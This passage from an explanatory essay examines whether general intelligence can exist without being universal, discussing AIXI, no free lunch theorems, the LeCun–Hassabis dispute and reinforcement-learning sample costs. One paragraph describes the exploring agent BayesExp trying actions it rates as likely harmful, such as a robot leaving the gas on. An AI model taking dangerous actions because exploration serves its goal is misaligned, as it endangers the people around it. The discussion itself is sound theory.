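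This seems to support those who want more built into the learner, since a powerful predictor's extra complexity is information it can't get by observing the sequence. However, Legg also found that the sequences that require complex predictors take an extraordinary amount of computation to generate. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. These sequences presumably include almost anything a robot will meet in a kitchen.

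That predictor is no more practical than AIXItl, though, because after n bits it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. The obstacle is again computation, so the theorem gives little reason to think that a general learner for this world needs a long program.

### Why the programming language matters for action

Changing the programming language causes a predictor to make only a limited number of extra mistakes, but it can ruin an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable policy, such as standing still forever, and construct an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever after the first deviation. Some programming languages give this environment a very short program, and therefore a very large weight.

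Suppose the household robot uses such a language, and this environment has about 91 per cent of the weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the robot expects at most about 0.09 from moving, because moving can bring a reward only in the environments that share the other 9 per cent. If it expects 0.2 from standing still, it will stand still, even if cleaning would in fact bring a reward of 1.

Further experience doesn't help. As long as the robot stands still, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so the punishing environment never loses weight. This is formally a soft bias, since every computable environment keeps some weight, but in practice it works like a hard one because the robot never collects the data that would overturn it.

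By Leike and Hutter's formula, programs written in the ordinary language need a translator of only about four bits to run in the dogmatic one. A predictor would make only a few more mistakes after this change of language, but the robot could lose almost all the reward available to it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a prior that stops AIXItl from taking any action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of why AIXI may never learn to act optimally.

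The measure of intelligence has the same weakness. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, constructs a language in which a chosen environment has the one-bit program "1", while every other environment's program starts with a long row of zeros. The chosen environment then gets half the weight, and all the others together get next to nothing. If that environment is a game of noughts and crosses, an agent's score depends almost entirely on how well it plays the game. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI scores close to zero in a suitable language, and that in another language an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible score.

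Hibbard also considered what happens without a preference for short programs. He took environments with a finite number of states, gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states, and required that no state ever occur twice. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a carefully designed learner and an agent that acts at random both score one half.

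The proof pairs each environment with a twin that differs only in the reward for one action in one state. An agent behaves identically in both until it reaches that state, and because it never returns there, it can't use what it learns. Across all the environments, each reward is therefore equally common at every step, whatever the agent does.

Hibbard considers the condition realistic because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe as a whole from returning to an earlier state. People still learn, by noticing that a new situation resembles an old one. He therefore proposed generating the test environments with short programs in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers. In such environments, similar actions usually have similar effects. This assumption is still very general, but it is about the physical world as well as the length of programs.

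### The defence of the theory as a standard

Defenders can reply that the harmful languages are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that we should regard them as unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a language natural. One proposal is to require short translators to and from some reference language, but then someone has to choose that language. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by looking for a stable set of weights over all languages, based on how easily they simulate one another, but he found that no such set exists.

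Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. BayesExp, an agent Tor Lattimore described in 2013, does this and comes on average to act as well as possible from wherever it finds itself, in every computable environment and whatever the language. But Leike and Hutter point out that it has to try actions that, by its own calculations, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. A household robot might have to leave the gas on to find out what happens. The agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where nothing it does makes any difference, because every action is then as good as possible.

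The main defence is that the theory was meant as a standard for intelligent systems, not a design for one. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a program that can drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. He offers AIXI as a definition of the problem AI research is trying to solve. Legg calls Solomonoff's theory an ideal but unattainable model, and shows how several practical statistical methods relate to it. Engineers can try to approximate the ideal, for example by training neural networks to imitate universal predictors.

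This defence works better for prediction than for action. A predictor that follows Solomonoff's theory will do well in any reasonable language, so engineers can measure practical predictors against it without worrying much about which language they choose. Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI may still serve as a "gold standard", but conclude that it is a relative one. Anyone who uses it to judge the household robot has to choose a language first, and that choice can determine whether cleaning the kitchen or standing still counts as more intelligent.

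## The view that intelligence can be general without being universal

People who take this middle position accept that universal intelligence would need too many resources to be practical. But they hold that a system can be more or less general across the tasks of this world, and that a practical system might be very general. A robot that could learn most of the jobs in homes, offices and workshops would be general enough, even if it could not cope with every computable world, and it might need far fewer resources than AIXI.

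Goertzel already allowed for this view in an April 2008 message, because he treated the amount of generality that finite processing power can provide as an open mathematical question. The mailing-list writer who replied did not try to answer that question.

### Working with too little

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Pei Wang requires an intelligent system, by definition, to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Its memory and speed are finite, its environment can surprise it, and new goals can arrive at any moment with any deadline. Most programs can't adjust their work to a deadline. An algorithm that takes three seconds gives the user nothing after two and no better result after four. A robot that met Wang's requirement could clear the table in the ten minutes before guests arrived, though less thoroughly than it would in an hour.

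Wang also asks that a system accept any content that comes in a form its sensors can register, including conflicting instructions and tasks it can't yet solve. This openness doesn't extend to information its sensors can't register, such as the smell of gas for a robot with no sense of smell.

Legg and Hutter considered this definition in 2007 and rejected it, calling the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines weren't intelligent. Wang replies that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system doesn't necessarily turn into an unlimited one as its resources grow. He also accepts the strange consequence that, under his definition, solving a problem no longer takes intelligence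 once people know an algorithm for it and have the hardware to run it.

One can reject that consequence and still accept Wang's point about design. AIXItl shows how a method that is ideal with unlimited resources can be useless with limited ones. But Wang's definition doesn't specify how many tasks a system with given resources could learn, so Goertzel's question remains open.

### LeCun and Hassabis

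In December 2025 LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that humans are highly specialized and their generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

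Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, but he argued that brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) are approximate Turing machines. He wrote that such an architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also pointed out that humans invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

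LeCun replied that the disagreement was largely about words. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, he conceded that the brain is Turing complete, or able in theory to carry out any computation. But he said it is highly inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions. In a later paper, LeCun, Goldfeder and their colleagues were more guarded, calling the brain's Turing completeness "far from an obvious fact". They answered the charge of confusion by saying that humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to every computable task.

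### Running a program and finding it

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealized computer with unlimited memory. With the right program, one such machine can carry out any computation that any computer can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same by following instructions, and in that sense the brain is an approximate Turing machine.

Even a cheap laptop is universal, in the sense that it can run any program given enough time and memory, but a new laptop hasn't learned anything. Magnus Carlsen could in principle beat every human player by working through a chess program by hand. At one step a second, he would need about 32 years to do what a processor running a billion steps a second does in one second. Somebody else would also have to give him the program. Finding it by blind search would take even longer, because the number of candidate programs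 doubles with every added bit.

Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about learning is too strong. Legg proved that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, so a brain or foundation model that is itself computable cannot learn everything computable from observation. A weaker claim is that for each computable task, some set of instructions would let the system do it. That may well be true of a person with enough paper, but it is equally true of a laptop.

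Hassabis's argument from history is better. The airliner is a stronger example than chess, because people invent games that suit human minds, while whether an airliner flies doesn't depend on what its designers find natural. But a 747 is the work of thousands of people who drew on centuries of recorded knowledge, so it is better evidence of what societies can do than of what a single brain can do. A list of human achievements also omits everything that humans failed at or never thought of trying. Even so, people do many things that evolution never selected them for, and anyone who calls humans narrow has to explain how.

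### A tiny fraction of all functions

LeCun is right that a brain can represent only a negligible fraction of possible functions. A million on-off inputs, roughly the number of fibres in the optic nerve, can form 2^1,000,000 different pictures, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions that sort those pictures into two groups. But a computer built from all the matter in the observable universe could also represent only a negligible fraction of them. The fraction is practically zero for an insect, a human and such a computer, so it can't be used to measure how specialized humans are.

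Which functions a learner can represent matters more. Suppose the household robot has 30 sensors and can learn only yes-or-no rules that depend on at most five of them. There are at most 142,506 × 2^32 such rules, or about 6 × 10^14. The number of all possible yes-or-no rules for 30 sensors has 323 million digits, so the robot can learn practically none of them. Yet the rules it can learn might include almost every rule a householder wants, such as when to run the vacuum cleaner or throw out the milk.

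Most of the other rules have no description much shorter than a table with a billion entries, which would take 34 years to dictate to the robot at one entry a second. The tasks that people can describe to one another are therefore also a tiny fraction of all functions. We need to know how much these tasks overlap with the ones a learner can handle, and LeCun's count doesn't measure that.

People are bad at some problems that are easy to describe, such as finding the longest route through a set of points. Only experiments can show how many such problems there are and how many of them matter.

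Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made a related point in his 2017 reply to Chollet. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, credits him with an elegant answer to people who use the no free lunch theorems against general intelligence: the theorems concern problems without any pattern, but the problems we care about have structure that a learner can exploit.

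Another LessWrong essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, dismisses the theorems more quickly, arguing that we don't need an intelligence that does well in all environments, "just in almost all/most". This holds only if "most" means most of the environments we are likely to meet. If every possible environment counts equally, most have no pattern to learn, and doing well in most of them is as hopeless as doing well in all. Yudkowsky's answer avoids this mistake but leaves open how much structure the world has and how easily a learner can find it.

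### One method or a maker of specialists

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* describes two ways a general intelligence might work. A compact one would use a single efficient method for all real-world domains, so getting better at prediction in one domain would make it better in others. An ensemble would select, combine or generate many narrow methods, each suited to a particular kind of problem.

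The essay, exploratory by its own description, tentatively concludes that humans are ensembles. Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave adults unable to tell faces apart, though they can still recognize objects, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. Experience also narrows the skill. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on different work, such as reading braille. These findings fit better with a brain that forms specialists in response to experience than with one that is born with a fixed set.

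A commenter on the essay distinguished a system with a fixed set of specialists, which can do little outside their domains, from one that might make a new specialist whenever a new kind of task came along. The commenter thought this difference more important than the one between compact and ensemble systems. The essay's author replied that they had mostly meant the second kind of system by the ensemble model. The commenter considered humans a mixture of the two, and more general the closer they come to the second.

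A system that makes narrow specialists can itself be general. Judged as a whole, it is as general as the range of tasks for which it can make a good specialist. The robot that learns five-sensor rules is a simple example, because its method for finding rules works equally well for milk, floors and sleeping people, even though each rule does only one job.

The 2008 mailing-list writer argued that a program that rewrites itself still has a fixed basic procedure, and that if this procedure is too general, learning again requires exponentially growing resources. The same argument applies to a system that makes specialists. A fixed procedure can limit what a system learns, as with the five-sensor robot, which can never learn a rule in which six sensors matter. But it doesn't have to exclude any computable rule. Solomonoff's predictor excludes none, and its problem is the amount of computation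 it needs. Whether a maker of specialists is narrow in a way that matters depends on which tasks it excludes and which it can learn only with impractical resources.

The two models also lead to different expectations about progress. Improving a compact intelligence would improve all its skills at once, whereas improving a maker of specialists would help it learn its next task faster but leave its existing skills unchanged. The contrast is only partial, because even a compact intelligence needs some knowledge that doesn't transfer, such as knowledge of many chess positions, which doesn't help anyone play Go.

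Getting the specialists in an ensemble to work together takes extra effort. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with invented scores for social, spatial and scientific ability, and takes a system's power to be the product of the three. In the example, a balanced system scoring (10, 10, 10) takes as much effort to build as a social specialist scoring (100, 5, 5), but has a power of only 1,000 compared with the specialist's 2,500. The essay then supposes that joining the social specialist to a spatial one, (5, 100, 5), yields just (21, 21, 5), a power of 2,205, which is less than either specialist has alone. The example shows how breadth could be possible but not worth the effort, though the numbers aren't evidence that this happens.

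A commenter on that essay gave the example of Columbus, who had to divide his time between courting royalty, inspecting ships and testing his crew. A specialist could advise him on each task, but someone had to weigh the three against one another. An ensemble would need to do the same, and it is hard to see how that ability could be narrow.

We could know that the world has structure without knowing which model fits it. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* suggests that more exploitable structure favours a compact method. The commenter who had objected to its two-way division replied by imagining a landscape in which height represents the quality of a solution. A flat plain with a hundred tall spikes offers a lot to exploit, but a searcher has to find each spike separately.

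### Whether AI already has human-level generality

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that intelligence can be general without being universal. They were writing about large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote the university's account of their article, they hold that general intelligence requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real depth within them, but not perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike design or superhuman ability. No human can control eight arms independently as an octopus does, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

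They look for evidence at three levels. The first is ordinary conversation, and the second is expert work, such as achieving gold-medal results in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few humans achieve. They judge that the best models have already reached the first two. Chen concludes that, insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too.

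Hassabis defends the idea of general intelligence, but in January 2026 he described current AI systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). LeCun instead judges intelligence by the ability to solve new problems without prior training, not by accumulated knowledge and skills, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. By this standard, even a gold medal may be weak evidence of intelligence if the model had practised on enough similar problems.

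Goldfeder and colleagues object that language alone isn't enough, and cite a test by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Chen and his colleagues answer demands for a body by pointing to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Hawking's case shows that a person can remain intelligent without moving much, but it doesn't show that someone could become intelligent that way, because he had the full use of his body as a child. The coffee test also measures more than movement, since the machine has to work out where a stranger keeps the cups.

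*Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply to the *Nature* article, criticizes it for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were interchangeable. The second term now carries other expectations, including OpenAI's standard of economically valuable work. A system could be broadly competent without meeting that standard.

### Verbal and factual disagreements

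LeCun was right that much of his disagreement with Hassabis is about words. Both accept that no finite system is universal, that every practical learner specializes to some degree, and that humans have learned to do a remarkably wide range of things. They differ over what to compare that range with, which no experiment could settle. Hassabis compares it with what human brains evolved to do and calls it "extremely general", while LeCun compares it with all possible functions and calls it specialized.

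The argument over language models is also partly about definitions. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. Chen and his colleagues mostly look at what models can already do, whereas LeCun asks how they cope with something new, so a model could meet their standard but not his.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone adopted the same vocabulary:

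- How much do the tasks of this world have in common? The more they share, the more of them a learner with a fixed budget can master.
- How much experience does a learner need before it can act well, if nobody tells it which details of its situation matter?
- When a learner has enough data, can it also find a good rule with an affordable amount of computation?
- Can a learner acquire the assumptions it needs from experience, or do its builders have to supply them? If some stay fixed, which tasks do they put out of reach?
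- With equal resources, how much worse is a broad system than a specialist at the specialist's own task?

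## What the no free lunch theorems prove

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no free lunch theorems as evidence against general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered earlier uses of them by pointing out that the problems we care about have structure. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about what follows from it. Several different results share the name, so it also matters which theorem they mean.

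### Five known answers and three unknown ones

Suppose the household robot has to learn when to throw out the milk, and only three of its sensors are relevant. The householder has shown it the right answer in five of the eight possible cases.

| Past its date? | Left out of the fridge? | Smells sour? | Throw it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
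| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | not yet seen |
| yes | yes | no | not yet seen |
| yes | yes | yes | not yet seen |

The rule "throw it out if it smells sour" fits all five answers. A robot that follows it will answer yes, no, yes in the three unseen cases. A contrary robot gives the same answers as the first in the five seen cases but answers no, yes, no in the other three. There are 2^3 = 8 ways to complete the table, and the two robots score as follows.

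| Number of completions | Sour-milk robot: correct out of 3 | Contrary robot: correct out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |

Over all eight completions, each robot gets 12 answers right, an average of 1.5 out of 3. Any other learner does equally well, because whatever three guesses it makes, all three are right in one completion, two are right in three completions, one is right in three completions, and none are right in one.

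So far we have only counted completions. Treating 1.5 as the score a robot should expect adds the uniform weighting, because it gives each completion a probability of one eighth. If the completion matching the sour-milk rule instead has a probability of one half, and the other seven share the rest equally, the sour-milk robot can expect 2.14 correct answers and the contrary robot 0.86.

With equal weights, the five known answers also provide no evidence about the unseen cases. Each is still a toss-up, like the missing row of the vacuum-cleaner table. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example that even if the sky has been blue for 1,000 years, a uniform weighting makes green as likely as blue tomorrow.

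But unequal weights don't always help. Suppose the sour-milk completion and its opposite each have a probability of 40 per cent, and the other six share the remaining 20 per cent equally. Each unseen case is still as likely to be a yes as a no, so every learner averages 1.5 again. Lattimore and Hutter note that various non-uniform weightings are symmetrical in this way. For some learners to do better than others, the weights must favour some answers over others in the cases the learner hasn't seen, and showing that the world isn't uniformly random doesn't establish that they do.

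### The general versions

David Wolpert proved the general result for learning from labelled examples in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). He measures a learner by its errors on inputs outside its training data. For any learner that has seen only some of a finite set of inputs, the expected error rate on the rest is the same as for random guessing if every way of labelling the inputs counts equally. That rate is one half for yes-or-no questions and three quarters for questions with four possible answers. Wolpert's result also covers labels that depend partly on chance.

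The result depends on how we measure error. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists the conditions for the simplest case: the labels contain no noise, error is the share of wrong answers, and only unseen inputs count. Suppose the robot may answer with a probability, and we measure the square of its error. A robot that always answers "50 per cent" then has a squared error of 0.25 per case, while one that always answers a definite yes or no has 0.5 on average. The first robot does better, although neither has learned anything.

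In 1994 Cullen Schaffer, working from a preprint of Wolpert's paper, presented the result as a conservation law for generalization performance. A learner that does better than guessing in some situations does worse in others, and the gains and losses cancel. The sour-milk robot scores 1.5 above chance in one completion and 0.5 above chance in three more, then falls below chance by the same total in the other four.

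Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem for search in 1997. Suppose the robot looks for the coldest spot in the fridge by measuring one spot after another, without repeats. If every possible assignment of temperatures to spots counts equally, all search methods do equally well on average after the same number of measurements. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a method that moves towards lower values finds low values no more reliably, on this average, than one that moves towards higher values.

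A later version of the theorem is about a single task rather than an average over all tasks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, take it from a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. For any learner that sees examples of at most half the possible inputs, there is a task on which its expected error over all inputs is at least one quarter, while another learner makes no errors on the same task. When all labellings count equally, the learner's average error on the unseen inputs is one half. Since at least half the inputs are unseen, its average error over all inputs is at least one quarter, and at least one labelling must produce an error as high as that average.

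This version needs no assumption about how likely different tasks are, but it proves less than it may seem to. The task the learner fails may have no pattern, and the other learner, which solves it, can be a program that already contains a table of the correct answers. Such a program would be useless for almost any other task.

The versions also differ in whether one learner can be better than another overall. Under the uniform average, no learner can. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot showing that for every computable predictor of endless sequences, there is another that does well in all the same cases and in some others. So no predictor is the best, but some are strictly more general than others. This fits the view that intelligence can be more or less general without being universal.

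### From "biased" to "narrow"

*Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, criticizes the use of Wolpert's theorem to support the claim that no one model can be the best at everything. It summarizes the actual result as "You can't learn from data without making assumptions". Mitchell had already argued in 1980 that a learner needs a bias, and the theorems make the point precise.

Others infer from the theorems that a general-purpose system, and even general intelligence itself, is impossible, because no method can beat any other on average. Hernández-Orallo (2019) describes this inference in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. It follows only if no single bias suits all the tasks that actually occur. The theorems don't establish that premise, because they cover all possible tasks and contain no information about which ones occur.

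A broad bias can do very little harm on the rules it doesn't fit. Suppose the robot with 30 sensors learned all of its roughly 6 × 10^14 five-sensor rules perfectly. By the conservation law, it would have to do worse than chance on other rules to make up for this. But there are so many other rules, nearly all of them patternless, that the average loss on each would be a decimal with more than 300 million zeros before its first nonzero digit.

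AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, makes the same point about the world as a whole. An artificial general intelligence has to perform well only in our universe, and the poor performance that offsets this can fall in universes that don't exist. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorems rule out general intelligence. But it doesn't establish that one bias suits all the tasks in our universe, and the theorems don't settle that question. Protein folding and household work might each have plenty of structure, but of such different kinds that a learner suited to one would be very bad at the other.

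The 2008 mailing-list writer argued that a learner without strong assumptions would need exponentially growing resources. The no free lunch theorems can't show whether a weak assumption is enough to make learning feasible, because they apply even to learners with unlimited memory and computing time.

### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Lattimore and Hutter replace the uniform weighting with Solomonoff's prior, which favours tables that short programs can produce. They first prove that some learner then does better than chance. The learner in their proof guesses yes for the remaining inputs if every label it has seen is a yes. As the number of inputs grows, the all-yes table keeps at least a fixed share of the weight, because a short program can print it at any length. The weights of tables that have only yeses in the training data but a no somewhere else shrink towards zero. The learner therefore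 gains more from its guess than it loses.

Lattimore and Hutter themselves call this first result "extremely weak". The learner has to see all but a fixed number of the inputs, and its advantage may be tiny. Their second result is more useful. It concerns a learner that chooses the simplest table consistent with its training data. When the training data cover a small share of the inputs, its error rate on the rest is at most roughly

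2K / (number of labelled examples),

where K is the complexity of the true table in bits. Suppose the robot has 20 sensors, the true rule takes 500 bits to describe, and the householder has labelled 100,000 of the 1,048,576 cases. The robot will then get at most about 2 per cent of the remaining cases wrong, even if we include the fixed costs in the proof.

The examples have to be well spread, though. Lattimore and Hutter consider 16 inputs, numbered in binary, whose correct label is their first digit. A learner trained on only the first eight gets only zeros as labels, so it predicts zero for the other eight and is wrong every time. A random selection would almost certainly have included some ones. The learner is also uncomputable, like Solomonoff's predictor, although Lattimore and Hutter suggest that ordinary compression programs could approximate it.

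Lattimore and Hutter describe the preference for simplicity as a universal bias, since it doesn't favour one style of structured problem over another. Wolpert disagrees that their argument refutes the no free lunch theorems. He says they assume a particular prior and then show that some learners do better under it, which is "completely consistent" with the theorems.

Wolpert also explains that he uses the uniform weighting as a tool for comparing learners and never meant to recommend it. A learner's expected performance depends on how well it is aligned with the actual distribution of problems. We multiply its score on each problem by that problem's probability and add up the results, as we did for the sour-milk robot. Anyone who claims that a learner will do well is therefore also making a claim about the probabilities. Saying that the weighting is unknown doesn't help, because if we average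 over all possible weightings, treating each equally, every learner again does equally well.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this last step only moves the uniform assumption up a level. They think Wolpert misplaces the burden of proof by asking users of a learning method to show that the true distribution favours it, because he has given no reason to start from a uniform one. They also doubt that a probability distribution over all learning situations means anything. If it represents degrees of belief, philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the uniform distribution as an objective default. If it represents physical chances, someone needs to explain what process produces learning situations.

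Wolpert is right that a simplicity prior is an assumption about the world. In a world of patternless tables, the sour-milk robot would do no better than the contrary one. But this doesn't support the claim that useful intelligence must be narrow. The assumption that the world has short descriptions applies to kitchens, proteins and planets, so a learner can depend on it without being tied to any one domain.

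### Learners that take a model as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald mainly argue that the theorems describe many practical learners misleadingly. The theorems treat a learner as a fixed function from data to answers, but many standard methods also need a model, which is the set of rules the user considers worth trying. The method itself is generic, and the user supplies the bias for each application by choosing the model.

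One such method, empirical risk minimization, picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data. With n random examples and a model containing |F| rules, its expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most

√(ln |F| / 2n).

Suppose we give the robot with 30 sensors the model "at most five sensors matter". The natural logarithm of 6 × 10^14 is about 34, so after 10,000 examples the robot's expected error is within about four percentage points of that of the best rule in the model. This holds in any household, provided the examples are a random sample of the situations the robot will face. By the same mathematics, a method that picks the rule with the most errors would come just as close to the worst rule in the model.

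This seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem, which implies that both methods do equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain why it doesn't. If every table counts equally, the true table will almost certainly be patternless, and every five-sensor rule will be right about half the time. The best rule is then almost no better than the worst, so it makes little difference which one a method finds. Wolpert's exclusion of cases already seen has too small an effect to explain the difference, because 10,000 examples are a tiny part of a billion cases. If all combinations of readings are equally common, leaving those examples out changes the expected error by at most about one in 100,000.

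They apply the same reasoning to cross-validation, in which a researcher holds back part of the data and chooses whichever of several learning methods predicts it best. Wolpert holds that without some assumption about the world, this has no more formal justification than choosing the method that predicts worst, though he admits that cases where the second procedure does better are hard to construct. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that cross-validation performs nearly as well as the best candidate method, while the opposite procedure performs nearly as badly as the worst. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, a simple version of cross-validation has an expected error within three percentage points of the best candidate's. This guarantee is useful if at least one candidate suits the task.

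The argument is a good defense of standard methods but a weaker defense of general intelligence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald emphasize that a method combined with a particular model still has a bias, and it will fail on tasks the model doesn't fit. If an engineer has to write one model for milk and another for navigation, the method is general, but the robot depends on the engineer for its generality. Cross-validation reduces this dependence by letting the robot itself choose among many models, but someone still has to provide them.

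Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, doesn't fit this division neatly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that such networks can represent practically any continuous function, so the model excludes very little. The bias seems to come largely from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions among the many that fit the data. The user may therefore supply much less of the bias for each new task.

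### Two uses of the theorems in 2026

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI to specialize, and the theorems support their claim that no system can be good at every possible task. But their goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence, also covers everything important that humans do. If the theorems ruled out a system that could learn all human tasks, they would also rule out superhuman adaptable intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their goal to important tasks, and defenders of artificial general intelligence can do the same.

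The theorems don't show that specialists are better at their own tasks, either. A program trained only on proteins may well predict their shapes better than a broad system with the same resources. If so, the reason is how well each learner's bias fits proteins and how each uses its resources, and we can't learn about either from an average over all possible tasks.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes instead that claims of general intelligence are undefined unless they specify a distribution of tasks. He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. An agent must meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task and transfer between tasks. Breadth requires the agent to reach a set score on all but a small share of the tasks it is likely to face.

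The demand to name the tasks is reasonable, and meeting it would settle some of the verbal disputes between people such as LeCun and Hassabis. But Majumdar's proof that generality depends on the distribution uses two extreme distributions, one made up entirely of a task the agent does well and the other of a task it does badly. A chess program would meet the breadth condition on a distribution containing only chess, so the definition captures generality only if we also require the distribution to be broad.

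Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make an agent lose its status as an AGI. His proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. A very small change can disqualify only an agent that is already close to that limit. For example, if a household robot is allowed to fail on 5 per cent of its tasks, replacing 6 per cent of them with a task it can't do would disqualify it. A change of 1 per cent would disqualify a robot that already failed on 4.5 per cent of its tasks, but not one that failed on 1 per cent.

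He ends his argument for banning distribution-free claims with a theorem about finite lists of tasks. It shows that an agent's average score under the least favourable weighting of the tasks equals its score on its worst task. He concludes that no agent can count as an AGI for reaching a fixed average score under every weighting. But a robot that scored 0.9 on each of 1,000 tasks would average 0.9 under every weighting, so one could call it general over those tasks without knowing how often each comes up. His conclusion holds if the list includes tasks that no single learner can do all of well, such as the eight completions of the milk table, because any set of guesses is entirely wrong for one of them.

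## How the cost of learning to act depends on states and actions

The third premise of the 2008 argument was that a truly general learner has to explore every combination of state and action. Since then, theorists of reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards, have worked out how much experience this takes and when an agent can avoid it. The premise is correct for worlds whose states have nothing in common. Under several assumptions about the form of a world, the experience needed doesn't depend on the number of states, but some of these assumptions are stronger than they look.

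### When states have nothing in common

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, study a learner with a simulator, which it can start in any state and with any action to see a sample of what happens next. The learner has to estimate the value of every action in every state to within an error ε. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs is

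SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and γ the discount factor. A simple method achieves this. It samples every state-action pair equally often, records how often each next state follows, and runs dynamic programming on the resulting model.

The household robot with 20 sensors has 4,194,304 state-action pairs. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 10. Estimating them to within 0.1 takes about 4 × 10^11 samples, or 100,000 for each pair. At one sample a minute, that would take about 800,000 years, and a 21st sensor would double the time. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the robot look further ahead, but it multiplies the number of samples by a million if the permitted error stays the same.

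Azar and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate of growth. In the worlds they use for the proof, we can picture each action in each state as starting its own machine, which gives one unit of reward per step until it breaks down. Small differences in how likely the machines are to break add up to large differences in total reward. Watching one machine provides no information about any other, so the learner has to test them all. The constants in the two proofs differ by a factor of about 550,000, so the formula is a better guide to how the amount of experience needed grows than to how long a particular robot would take to learn.

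A real robot can't choose which state to start in, and it has to continue from wherever its actions take it. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of results from 2018 to 2025, reports that such an agent needs about SAH³/ε² attempts of H steps each to find a nearly optimal policy, again ignoring constants and logarithms. With H = 10, this is again 4 × 10^11, but each attempt now takes ten steps. Learning without a simulator is therefore slower, but the number of attempts still grows in proportion to the number of states.

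Neither formula grows exponentially with the number of states, even though the number of possible policies does. One visit to a state gives evidence about every policy that might pass through it, so a robot that uses dynamic programming never has to test policies one at a time. The 2008 writer's claim of exponential growth is therefore right about this kind of world if it refers to growth with the number of sensors.

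### Finding a sequence of thirty moves

Suppose the robot has to open a door with a 30-step combination. At each step it presses one of two buttons. The right one takes it to the next step, and the wrong one leads to a dead end, where it has to wait for the attempt to finish. It receives a reward only for opening the door.

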